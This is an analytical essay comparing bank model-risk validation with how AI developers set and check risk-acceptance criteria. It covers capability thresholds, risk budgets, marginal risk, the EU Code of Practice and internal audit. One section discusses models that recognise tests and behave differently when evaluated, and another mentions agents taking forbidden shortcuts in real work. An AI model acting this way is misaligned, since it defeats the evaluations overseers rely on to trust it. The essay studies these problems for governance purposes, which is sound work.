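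For agents, the length of the task matters too. Nagaraj and Lee assume that each step has a probability *h* of a harmful action, so the probability of at least one in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. If *h* is 1 in 10,000, that probability is 1% over 100 steps and 9.5% over 1,000. An agent that looks safe in short tests may be much less safe when it works unsupervised for a day.

Developers can also watch for precursors, as banks watch for missed payments in the first months of a mortgage. Near misses and failures of single safeguards are common enough to count. Banks know from past loans how often missed payments end in default, but nobody knows how often a filter failure would end in a successful attack. Developers therefore have good reason to act when precursors rise, but they can't tell from the rise how large the risk is.

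### Changing models with open-ended uses

Bank validators largely assume that a model will behave the same way until the next review. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, describe an imagined hedge fund for which this assumption fails. Its trading model retrains every month and depends on another company's language model. If that company updates its model, the fund's returns can shift even though no component is broken and no alert goes off. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that an agent may also act differently on identical instructions, and that its behaviour depends on the documents, tools and other agents available to it as well as on the model.

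Nagaraj and Lee would make every new version of the underlying model a reason to validate again. A developer is better placed than a bank to do this because it decides when the model changes. But new versions come quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months in 2026, and a yearly review, the kind US agencies expected until April, would have covered at most one of them. A developer that cannot fully validate every version could repeat a fixed set of tests each time and return to full validation when any result moves by more than a set amount, which it would have to choose before seeing the results.

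Open-ended use is a harder problem. Banks usually begin developing a model by stating clearly what it is for, and the Federal Reserve recommends that they consider further analysis before extending it to a new use. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo tried to preserve this approach in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025), written before the 2026 revision. They adapted the 2011 guidance to generative AI one use at a time, for example for a tool that summarises phone calls from customers with complaints. Validators would assess the tool's conceptual soundness by reviewing the choice of underlying model, the wording of its instructions and the quality of any human-labelled examples. For outcomes analysis, they would test for invented facts, offensive language and vulnerability to attack.

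This is a workable plan for a bank, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They consider it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of the data behind the underlying model. Randomness in the model's outputs can prevent validators from reproducing them exactly. Staff can also easily use a general-purpose model for something the bank never approved.

The bank can respond by approving only the complaint summariser, but the company that trained the underlying model cannot limit its approval in this way because it sells the model for uses that nobody has listed. It can instead validate claims about particular harms, such as the claim that the model does not enable people with basic scientific training to make a known weapon. Because such a claim is negative, the evidence for it is only as good as the testers' attempts to disprove it. Their failure to get dangerous help from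 the model is weak evidence if they gave up after a day.

### Models that recognise a test

A mortgage model calculates the same default risk for a validator as for a loan officer. A language model may detect signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario, and behave differently than it would with real users. It could then pass validation and fail in use. Nagaraj and Lee find no equivalent for this in banking.

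The rule of three shows how much damage test recognition can do to the evidence. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining (1 − *r*) × *n* tests carry information, so the upper bound on its failure rate in real use rises from 3/*n* to

3 / ((1 − *r*) × *n*)

If the model recognises 90% of 30,000 tests, a clean result supports a bound of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no bound, however many are run. Validators rarely know how many tests the model recognises, since it may recognise one without any visible sign. The calculation also assumes that the unrecognised tests are typical of real use, which they may not be.

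Recognising a test can make a model look better or worse. For example, a model that takes a scenario for fiction might do something that it would not do to real people. Either way, the results become a poor guide to its behaviour outside the test.

Nagaraj and Lee recommend realistic tests that developers have held in reserve. Validators can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in samples of real work. If it takes forbidden shortcuts in 2% of real tasks but in none of the matching tests, they should distrust the tests. This comparison works only once the model is in use, so it suits a limited release better than deciding whether to allow any use. It is also unlikely to catch behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

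### Who bears the losses

JPMorgan bore the London Whale losses itself. The prospect of such losses gives a bank's owners a reason to pay for validation even if no supervisor requires it. An AI developer would face lawsuits and lose customers if someone used its model to help cause a catastrophe, but most of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision to accept the risk. Banks differ from AI developers in this respect only by degree, since the 2008 financial crisis also hurt many people who had never dealt with the failing banks.

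The bank definition of model risk needs changing before AI developers use it. In 2011 US agencies defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences, but SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve and its partners, refers to "adverse financial consequences". If a developer adopted the newer wording, a model that helped a stranger make a weapon would count as a risk only to the extent that it cost the company money.

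Banks also hold capital against unusually large losses. Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons why capital has no counterpart for AI agents. First, capital and trading losses are both measured in money, whereas leaked records and physical harm have no agreed common unit. Second, a dollar of capital covers a loss from any source, but staff who review an agent's actions cannot substitute for a backup system. Third, and most important, a bank can replace lost money later, but nobody can take back stolen data.

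They illustrate the last point with invented figures. A company wants its average loss in the worst 1% of cases to stay below $2,500, but an irreversible event costing at least $50,000 has a probability of about 0.6%. That event alone makes up more than half of the worst 1% of cases and brings their average to nearly $30,000. Better detection after the event cannot bring the company within its limit, so the company has to prevent the event, for example by never giving the agent permission to make such a payment. This conclusion depends on the assumption that human review cannot stop the irreversible action. Review can also prevent the event if a person approves each payment before it goes out.

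Shared models add to the problem. If 100 companies use separate models that each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given month, about one company will have a serious failure each month. If they all use the same model and the flaw is in that model, there is a 1% chance each month that all 100 fail together. Nagaraj and Lee therefore give no credit for diversification across agents that share a model. A developer's validators have to consider the combined effect on all its customers, which no single customer can see.

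Finally, bank supervisors can send examiners into a bank, read its internal records and order changes. In 2026 they began asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). No supervisor has a comparable routine presence inside AI developers. But US bank supervision has become less strict. In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The request warned that these policies could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

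### Whether the comparison misleads

Banks' record gives reason to doubt that developers should copy them. JPMorgan's independent review group still approved the faulty value-at-risk model. A developer could likewise complete every form without changing anything about its launches. Finance has not solved AI governance either. Aldridge and Krawciw looked at 75 large US money managers whose regulatory filings disclosed AI use, and only 24 reported a formal policy for it.

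Borrowed formulas could also give false precision. Di Francesco and colleagues quote a British review of the 2008 crisis, which found that "Mathematical sophistication ended up not containing risk, but providing false assurance". Banks at least had market data for their formulas. A developer might multiply guesses about the number of attackers, the chance that a filter fails and the chance that a weapon works, and get a figure that looks as reliable as a bank's. Nagaraj and Lee say their numbers are illustrative, but a company in a hurry to launch might be less careful.

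Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is more optimistic. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, he argues that examiners can use some of their existing tools to make sure that banks' AI operates safely. His argument concerns AI inside banks, where examiners have access and authority, so it only partly supports the use of bank methods by AI developers.

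JPMorgan's case is weaker evidence against bank practice than it seems, because its reviewers asked for less back-testing than the practice calls for. The rule of three makes it harder to overstate the evidence through false precision. A developer that reports 300 tests without a failure as proof of safety has to admit that the results are compatible with a failure rate of almost 1%.

The more serious objection is that developers may comply only formally, since a thorough validation and an empty one can produce similar documents. In 2011, US agencies suggested that banks record the cases in which validation changed a model or its use, and a similar record would help here. If a developer's validators have reviewed ten launches without delaying one, narrowing access or forcing a change to a filter, outsiders have good reason to question how thorough the reviews were.

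## Setting the criteria for accepting a risk

Validators can judge whether the evidence supports a developer's claims, but whether the risk is acceptable depends on a criterion. Writing one involves four choices. The first is whether to limit the risk itself, meaning the probability and severity of a harm, or to limit the model's capabilities as a stand-in. The second is whether to count all the risk people face or only the marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to a stated baseline. The third is whether to judge each kind of harm separately or add them up. The fourth is whether the company or a public body sets the limit.

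### Limits in older industries

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts the US limit for airliners, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, into one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The limit applies to each kind of failure separately. Regulators derived it from the past rate of serious accidents, which was about one in a million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, so regulators allowed one such accident in ten million hours for all systems together. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 kinds of potentially catastrophic failure and gave each a hundredth of that total.

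The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island, and defined them relative to the risks people already face. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. The plant should also add no more than 0.1% to their risk of fatal cancer. These goals correspond to annual risks of death of roughly 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000, respectively. Engineers cannot observe such small risks directly, so the Commission's staff use proxies, such as a limit of one core damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

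In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, set the limit of tolerable risk for workers at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. For members of the public, who have not chosen the risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000. The regulator considers risks below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, companies have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, which Di Francesco and colleagues define as reducing it until further reduction becomes disproportionate to the benefit. A factory that exposes its neighbours to a risk of 1 in 50,000 is within the limit, but if a cheap valve would halve that risk, the factory still has to fit it.

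Limits on individual risk would do little to restrain AI developers. Suppose a model created a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year of a pandemic that killed a million people. Among eight billion people, each person's risk of dying in it would be about 1 in 80 million a year, far below the level that Britain considers broadly acceptable. But the pandemic would kill a million people at once, which averages out to 100 deaths a year. For large accidents, Britain's Health and Safety Executive has a separate criterion, which treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A limit for AI would have to be of this kind, based on how likely an event is to kill many people.

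### Capability thresholds as a stand-in

AI developers mostly limit capabilities as a proxy for harm, because before release they can test what a model can do but not how many people will try to misuse it. The nuclear industry also uses a proxy, the frequency of core damage. But nuclear engineers have modelled how often core damage leads to a release of radiation and how many people a release would harm, so they can explain why once in 10,000 years is the right limit. AI developers have not linked capabilities to harm in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve developers' frameworks and found that none demonstrated that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance.

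Measure 4.1 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to justify how they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. They must generally define tiers of risk in terms of the model's capabilities, and may add other measures, such as estimates of the risk or of the model's tendency to behave in a certain way. Tiers are compulsory for the four kinds of risk that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, a company may use a different criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

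The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can already do. For example, a company might have three tiers for biology: the model answers textbook questions, it guides a beginner through making a known pathogen, and it replaces a leading specialist. Once its model can do all three, no tier is left to trigger stronger safeguards, so the company has to write a fourth. It also has to outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

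The company then has to explain how it uses the tiers to make decisions, and justify why this keeps each risk and the overall risk acceptable. This is the hardest part, and the Code's requirements for connecting a test score with a risk are loose. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". A company could comply by declaring that moderate risks are acceptable and that its model's risk is moderate. The AI Office would then have to judge whether the justification was good enough.

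### Safety margins

Measure 4.1 also requires companies to include a safety margin when they apply their criteria. The margin must allow for three sources of error. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example when somebody connects it to better tools. The tests may have missed some of its capabilities. And users may get around the safeguards or switch them off. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify a size.

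Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would give warning before a model reached a dangerous ability, while it still needed six times as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to get there. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that a year later it found it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer, and could not predict the buffer with confidence using its methods. It had relied on rough predictions instead. The company replaced the number with a general requirement for informal estimates. It was honest about the state of the science, but without a fixed number, nobody outside the company can check whether the margin has shrunk.

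### Turning a tolerance into indicators

Campos, Papadatos and their co-authors, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, propose a way to connect capabilities with risk. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to express this as probability times severity per year, for example a maximum chance of a given amount of economic damage. If severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario in words and put a number only on its probability.

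Next, the developer breaks each scenario into steps and estimates how much the model would help with each one. For a cyberattack, it might ask a panel of experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company. Results on a test made of those tasks would relate directly to a real-world risk, unlike results on most benchmarks.

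The developer uses this analysis to set thresholds in pairs. One is for a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of danger such as the score on the hacking test. The other is for a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as how many times a month users get past them. If the model reaches the first threshold, the safeguards have to meet the second. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must protect it against theft at security level 3 out of 5 to keep the chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

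The tolerance and the two thresholds are linked, so choosing any two determines the third. A developer with a fixed tolerance and only weak safeguards, for example, can work out how capable a model it may build. Campos and colleagues think developers will often be in this position, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks. They also advise doing most of the work before the final training run. This work does not require the finished model, and developers are under less pressure at that stage to weaken a criterion to allow a launch.

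The weak point is estimating how much a given ability changes the probability of harm, which Campos and colleagues concede "remains challenging" with current methods. They also recommend tracking changes outside the company, such as criminals' growing use of language models, because these can raise the risk even if the model stays the same.

### A worked risk budget

The following example uses invented inputs. A developer will tolerate an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year that somebody carries out a catastrophic biological attack with its model's help. Five groups a year attempt such an attack, and each succeeds with a probability of 1 in 100,000. An unprotected model would make success ten times likelier. At such low probabilities, the chance of at least one success is very nearly the sum of the separate chances:

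Without the model: 5 × 1/100,000 = 0.5 in 10,000 a year

With the unprotected model: 5 × 10/100,000 = 5 in 10,000 a year

Added risk: 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 in 10,000 a year

If safeguards stop a share *s* of the added risk, 4.5 × (1 − *s*) in 10,000 remains. To keep this at or below 1 in 10,000, *s* must be at least 1 − 1/4.5, or about 78%. A threefold safety margin lowers the limit to about 0.33 in 10,000, so *s* must be at least 1 − 1/13.5, or about 93%. Safeguards that stop 90% leave 0.45 in 10,000, which is within the original limit but above the one with the safety margin.

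The next table shows what happens if one input is wrong by a factor of ten. Risks are per 10,000 a year.

| Inputs | Added risk without safeguards | Risk left after safeguards | Limit of 1 | Limit with threefold margin (0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed, safeguards stop 90% | 4.5 | 0.45 | Pass | Fail |
| 50 attempts a year instead of 5 | 45 | 4.5 | Fail | Fail |
| One attempt every two years | 0.45 | 0.045 | Pass | Pass |
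| Model makes success 100 times likelier | 49.5 | 4.95 | Fail | Fail |
| Safeguards stop 99% | 4.5 | 0.045 | Pass | Pass |

The model would meet the basic limit without safeguards if there were one attempt every two years, but with 50 attempts a year, safeguards would have to stop about 98% of the added risk to meet it. A threefold margin protects against a threefold error, and few people would claim to know the number of serious attempts that precisely.

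The share of attempts that the safeguards stop is the easiest input to test. By the rule of three, about 40 independent, realistic attacks without a success would support the claim that fewer than 7.4% get through, as the stricter rule requires. Testing is harder when attackers can try repeatedly, because a filter that blocks 90% of requests may then stop far less than 90% of the risk. But testing the model cannot show how many groups will try or how often they would succeed without it. Validators should therefore spend much of their effort on those two inputs, even though the developer will probably have more evidence about its filters.

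With the same inputs, a capability threshold can also leave a less capable model adding more risk than a more capable one. Suppose the developer requires safeguards only for models that make success at least five times as likely. A model that makes success three times as likely would need no safeguards, and would add 5 × 2/100,000, or 1 in 10,000, to the annual risk. The more capable model, with safeguards that stop 95% of attempts to misuse it, would add less than a quarter of that.

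Arithmetic does not help with choosing the tolerance. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is only twice as strict as the British criterion for an accident that kills 50 people, but a biological attack could kill thousands of times as many.

### Marginal risk

In the example, the developer counted only the risk that its model added to a world without such models. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model without safeguards, the risk is 5 in 10,000 a year whatever the developer does, because attackers can use the competitor's model. The developer's model adds almost no risk to this new baseline, even without safeguards.

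Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the main case for taking other developers' actions into account. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable regardless of what others did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version dropped that approach. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. A strict limit on absolute risk could therefore leave the world less safe. A simpler argument is that withholding a model that adds no risk deprives people of its benefits without protecting anyone.

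Both arguments are sound for one company that takes the others' behaviour as given, but they fail when every company reasons the same way. If two developers each release an unprotected model, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing. Neither has added any marginal risk, yet the risk is ten times what it was before either model existed. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry for this reason.

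The baseline also moves over time. A developer that compares each model with the previous one can approve a long series of small increases in risk. It can avoid this by fixing the baseline to a date. Anthropic does so in its threshold for novel weapons, which concerns work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

Comparisons with competitors are also hard to verify. A company seldom knows how well another's safeguards work, and it has a commercial reason to assume they are weak. Two models are not perfect substitutes, either. Some would-be attackers will use whichever model they already pay for, so a second unprotected model may well add some risk.

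Anthropic's policy includes several checks on the marginal-risk argument. If the company considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument to justify going ahead, it has to publish what it knows about competitors, how this affected its assessment, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument's role is major.

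Some of Anthropic's remaining commitments also depend on its competitors. If it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else would soon have one, it would delay development until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. If all competitors with such models could make strong arguments for this, it would either match their safety or delay development. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either case applies.

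In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Stelling and colleagues found such a clause in the 2025 version of the policy, and OpenAI had one as well. The 2026 rewrite therefore made an existing exception much more prominent. A developer can still act alone despite competition. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026).

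A developer can reasonably use marginal risk to decide whether withholding a model would help anyone, but it is a poor measure of whether people are safe. A company that reports only the marginal figure leaves the public unaware of the 5 in 10,000, which a government would need to know to decide whether to restrain all the companies at once. Anthropic at least commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small.

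### Adding risks together

A company that accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of each of the four specified risks in the EU Code accepts a total chance of up to 4 in 10,000 per year. Measure 4.1 requires the overall risk to be acceptable too, but lets companies decide how to combine the individual risks.

Campos and colleagues suggest treating the tolerance as a budget. The developer first sets the total and then divides it among the risks, much as aviation regulators divided theirs among 100 kinds of failure. A developer that particularly wants its model to be good at programming might give a larger share to cyberattacks. In the worked example, a total of 1 in 10,000 split equally among four risks leaves 0.25 in 10,000 for biological attacks. The safeguards would then have to stop 94% of the added risk, or 98% with the threefold margin. Safeguards that stop 90% would fall short even without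 the margin.

A single risk budget can cover different harms only if they have a common unit. Deaths from a pandemic and damage from a cyberattack can both go into a budget for "catastrophes", but the developer has to decide how large each must be to count. Safeguards can also fail together, as when somebody steals a model's weights and its filters against biological and cyber misuse are both lost. The average total harm is still the sum of the average harms from each risk, but the chance of several disasters at once is higher than if the safeguards failed independently.

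The same problem exists across the industry. If ten developers each add a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 1% over a decade. Each developer is within its own limit, but none of them can enforce a limit on the total.

### The criteria of four developers

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, effective from 8 July, as current on 2 December 2026. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the table describes the policy versions that Stelling and colleagues rated in 2025. The companies may have replaced these versions since then.

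| Developer | Capability thresholds | Harm to prevent | Rule for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Existential threats or destabilisation of global systems | Explain whether the benefits justify the risks |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels | Death or grave injury of thousands, or damage of hundreds of billions of dollars | Halt further development at the Critical level |
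| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels, mostly one per risk | "Severe harm", not defined | Security matched to capability, and misuse safeguards largely at the company's discretion |
| Meta | Abilities that enable described threat scenarios | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as large-scale fraud | Stop if safeguards fail and the model would "uniquely enable" the outcome |

None of the four developers states what probability of harm it would accept. OpenAI comes closest to setting a limit on risk because it puts numbers on severity. Meta describes its outcomes in the most detail, but its criterion covers only models that "uniquely enable" them, so a model that enables an attack would not count if another model already did. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to levels of protection against theft and explains why. It explicitly sets no acceptance criteria for misaligned models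 because it regards its thresholds for them as exploratory.

Anthropic differs most from the others, because its policy now separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel weapons, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is close to a limit on added risk, though without a number. Anthropic expects to meet some of these recommendations but does not commit to them unconditionally. It does commit to publishing an assessment of each risk and of the total risk, with its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify them.

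Weighing risks against benefits is a legitimate way to decide whether to accept a risk, and the British duty to reduce risk involves a similar comparison. But in Britain the comparison applies only to risks below a fixed limit. Above that limit, ordinarily no benefit justifies the risk, whereas Anthropic's policy sets no such limit.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who also work or have worked at SaferAI, first published their rating in December 2025. They turned the scheme by Campos and colleagues into 65 weighted criteria in four areas of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on every criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. They scored firm commitments higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the areas and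 another for governance, and two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

In a 2026 revision, Anthropic scores highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, scores 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median is 18%, and Cohere scores lowest, at 8%. A hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

Setting and applying limits is the industry's weakest area. Even the imaginary company would score 39% for analysing and evaluating risks, and OpenAI, the best real one, scores 28%. No developer reaches 25% for defining a risk tolerance, and none expresses its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. None scores above 10% for setting measurable targets for misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

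The scores measure what companies have promised in one kind of document, not what they do. A developer can follow strict limits internally but publish little, or promise a lot and not deliver. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. They also rated whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company can earn points for a precise threshold that is far too high. Anthropic's 34% score is for its 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten.

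The raters are not neutral about the rating scheme either. Campos and Papadatos helped to write both the scheme and the rating, and SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. AI Lab Watch, which also looks at matters outside the frameworks, ranks the companies in a different order, giving Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The ranking therefore deserves less weight than the findings on particular criteria. The raters published quotations and reasons for those findings, and anyone can check, for example, that a framework contains no probability.

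### Numbers or words

The worked example supports the case against numerical limits. Changing one guess by a factor of ten reversed the verdict, and a developer that wants to launch can choose the guess that allows it. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for strong arguments instead of fixed tests. Setting a number too early may also distract from dangers that nobody has modelled.

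A company that calls its risk "low" has made the same guesses as one that gives numbers, but has not written them down. If it thought there were 50 serious attempts a year, it would presumably choose a different word. Numbers let a validator find the guess the decision depends on and ask for evidence. They also show when a company loosens its standard, for example by moving its tolerance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A company that only says "low" could accept ten times as much risk without editing its policy.

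The case for numerical criteria is stronger, provided that developers do not base the decision on a single best estimate. A developer could ask several people outside the product team for a range for each input, publish the ranges, and require the model to meet the criteria with values near the pessimistic end. In the example, this would mean planning for 50 attempts a year if experts considered that figure plausible. If the ranges are so wide that almost any model would fail, the developer does not know whether the risk is acceptable. It can then justify a release only on other grounds, such as benefits or marginal risk, and should say so.

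### Who sets the limit

Public regulators set the limits on risk in aviation and nuclear power, and Campos and colleagues think they should do the same for AI through a democratic process. Most victims of a catastrophe would have had no say in the developer's decision. Britain sets a stricter limit on risk to the public than on risk to workers, which reflects the same concern.

Regulators know less about the models than the developers do, and a limit in law is slow to correct. The US had operated commercial nuclear plants for almost three decades before it adopted its safety goals. But choosing how much risk the public should bear takes less technical knowledge than measuring the risk, so a regulator could set the tolerance and leave it to developers to show that they meet it.

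The EU Code requires companies to choose their limits in advance, which CSET considers critical. A company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model falls under the rules for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. But the Code weakens this protection by letting the company revise the framework after that, even once it has seen test results. The company must record how and why it made the changes and give the AI Office the new version within five working days.

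Some developers now favour more outside control. Anthropic's policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists risk assessment requirements first among five principles for US legislation. He accepts that the risks can never be zero but thinks the right choices can make them "very small".

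Campos and colleagues propose that, until a regulator defines "very small", each developer should publish its own risk tolerance, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. In the 2025 rating, eleven of the twelve developers scored 0% for seeking outside guidance on their risk tolerance, and Google DeepMind scored 10%.

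## Validation inside the company and the written decision

Once a developer has a criterion, somebody has to decide whether a model meets it. Employees who know the model well and usually want it released do most of that work. Older industries deal with this conflict of interest by splitting the work between people who report to different managers.

### The three lines

Auditors call the usual division of duties the three lines. The managers who run a business are responsible for the risks it creates. A risk or compliance department monitors those managers and challenges their judgment. Internal auditors check the work of both and report to the board. In the bank with the mortgage model, the three lines are the lending department, the validators and the internal auditors.

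Measure 8.1 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* adapts this scheme to AI developers and gives the board a role of its own:

- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- **Ownership:** executives who run research or product development manage the risks that come from their work.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors this work and conducts the risk assessments.
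- **Assurance:** a head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether the company's processes are adequate.

A company is presumed to have fulfilled the measure if it meets four conditions. One is that the executive who monitors risk is not also responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may create the risk. Otherwise, the person who promised a June launch would also have to judge whether June is too early. A company that combines the roles can still comply, but it has to show by other means that it has defined responsibilities clearly. Small and medium-sized companies get the presumption on easier terms.

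The scheme has a gap because monitoring staff who write the risk assessment cannot also validate it. Banks avoid this problem by having a model's developers document and defend it, while validators only review. An AI developer that follows the Code therefore needs two groups under the monitoring executive, one to write the assessment and one to validate it, or must bring in people from elsewhere. Internal auditors are not ideal for this because they would later have to audit their own work.

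Measure 8.2 requires companies to give people in all these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The computing power requirement is specific to AI. A validator without computing power cannot repeat the developers' tests and has to trust their results.

### The case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argues for internal auditors in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, which he first circulated in 2023. Directors are supposed to supervise a company's executives but depend on them for most of what they know about the company. Auditors who report directly to the board would give it a second source of information about the level of risk and the quality of the company's controls. They could also find ineffective practices and receive complaints from staff who do not trust their managers. Schuett does not think internal audit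 would be sufficient, but he considers it an obvious first step because other industries already know how to do it.

He also lists the drawbacks: audits slow people down, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the benefit depends on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last is a real worry in AI, where few people can judge a virology test and fewer still of those who can would choose a career in audit. But some serious failures, such as the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, take little technical skill to find.

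Anthropic found several lapses when it reviewed its own compliance in 2024. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques could have made the model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, because it had found that rushing made the tests worse. That may well have been the right fix, but Anthropic both broke the rule and rewrote it. An auditor could have reported the lapse to the board separately from the proposed change.

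Banks' experience suggests that having separate risk and audit teams is not enough to ensure that decisions are challenged. In 2013 Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a misplaced sense of security, and that risk staff and auditors had lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue.

### Who assesses, who challenges and who decides

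Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and the power to force changes. The table shows how three AI developers divide the work, according to their own documents.

| Developer | Who assesses | Who challenges | Who decides | Role of the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, who also draft the risk report | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report after approval, but must approve it themselves if marginal risk plays a major role |
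| OpenAI | Preparedness staff | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Senior leadership | A board committee oversees the decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare a safety case | A corporate governance body | The same body | No stated role |

The main strength of Anthropic's internal validation is expertise. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk report, so many people who understand the subject can object to it. Reviewers look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence, and their comments go with the report to the two decision-makers, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The reviewers cannot block anything, and the policy does not specify what happens if the two decision-makers disagree.

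Independence is weaker at Anthropic. In October 2024 it appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its Chief Science Officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. He took over from the Chief Technology Officer. Under Measure 8.1, an executive responsible for research is a natural owner of the risk, but someone else must monitor it if the company wants the presumption of compliance. Anthropic would therefore need someone other than Kaplan to do the monitoring.

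The officer also has a lot of power, because the same person approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, and proposes changes to it with the chief executive. Anthropic limits this power by requiring the board to approve changes to the policy and by letting employees report suspected breaches to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If a report is about the officer, a director must also receive it. An outside firm also reviews, about once a year, whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

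Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. The group consists of senior people from across the company, which gives it standing, but leadership appoints them. The board can reverse leadership's decisions, including a decision to launch.

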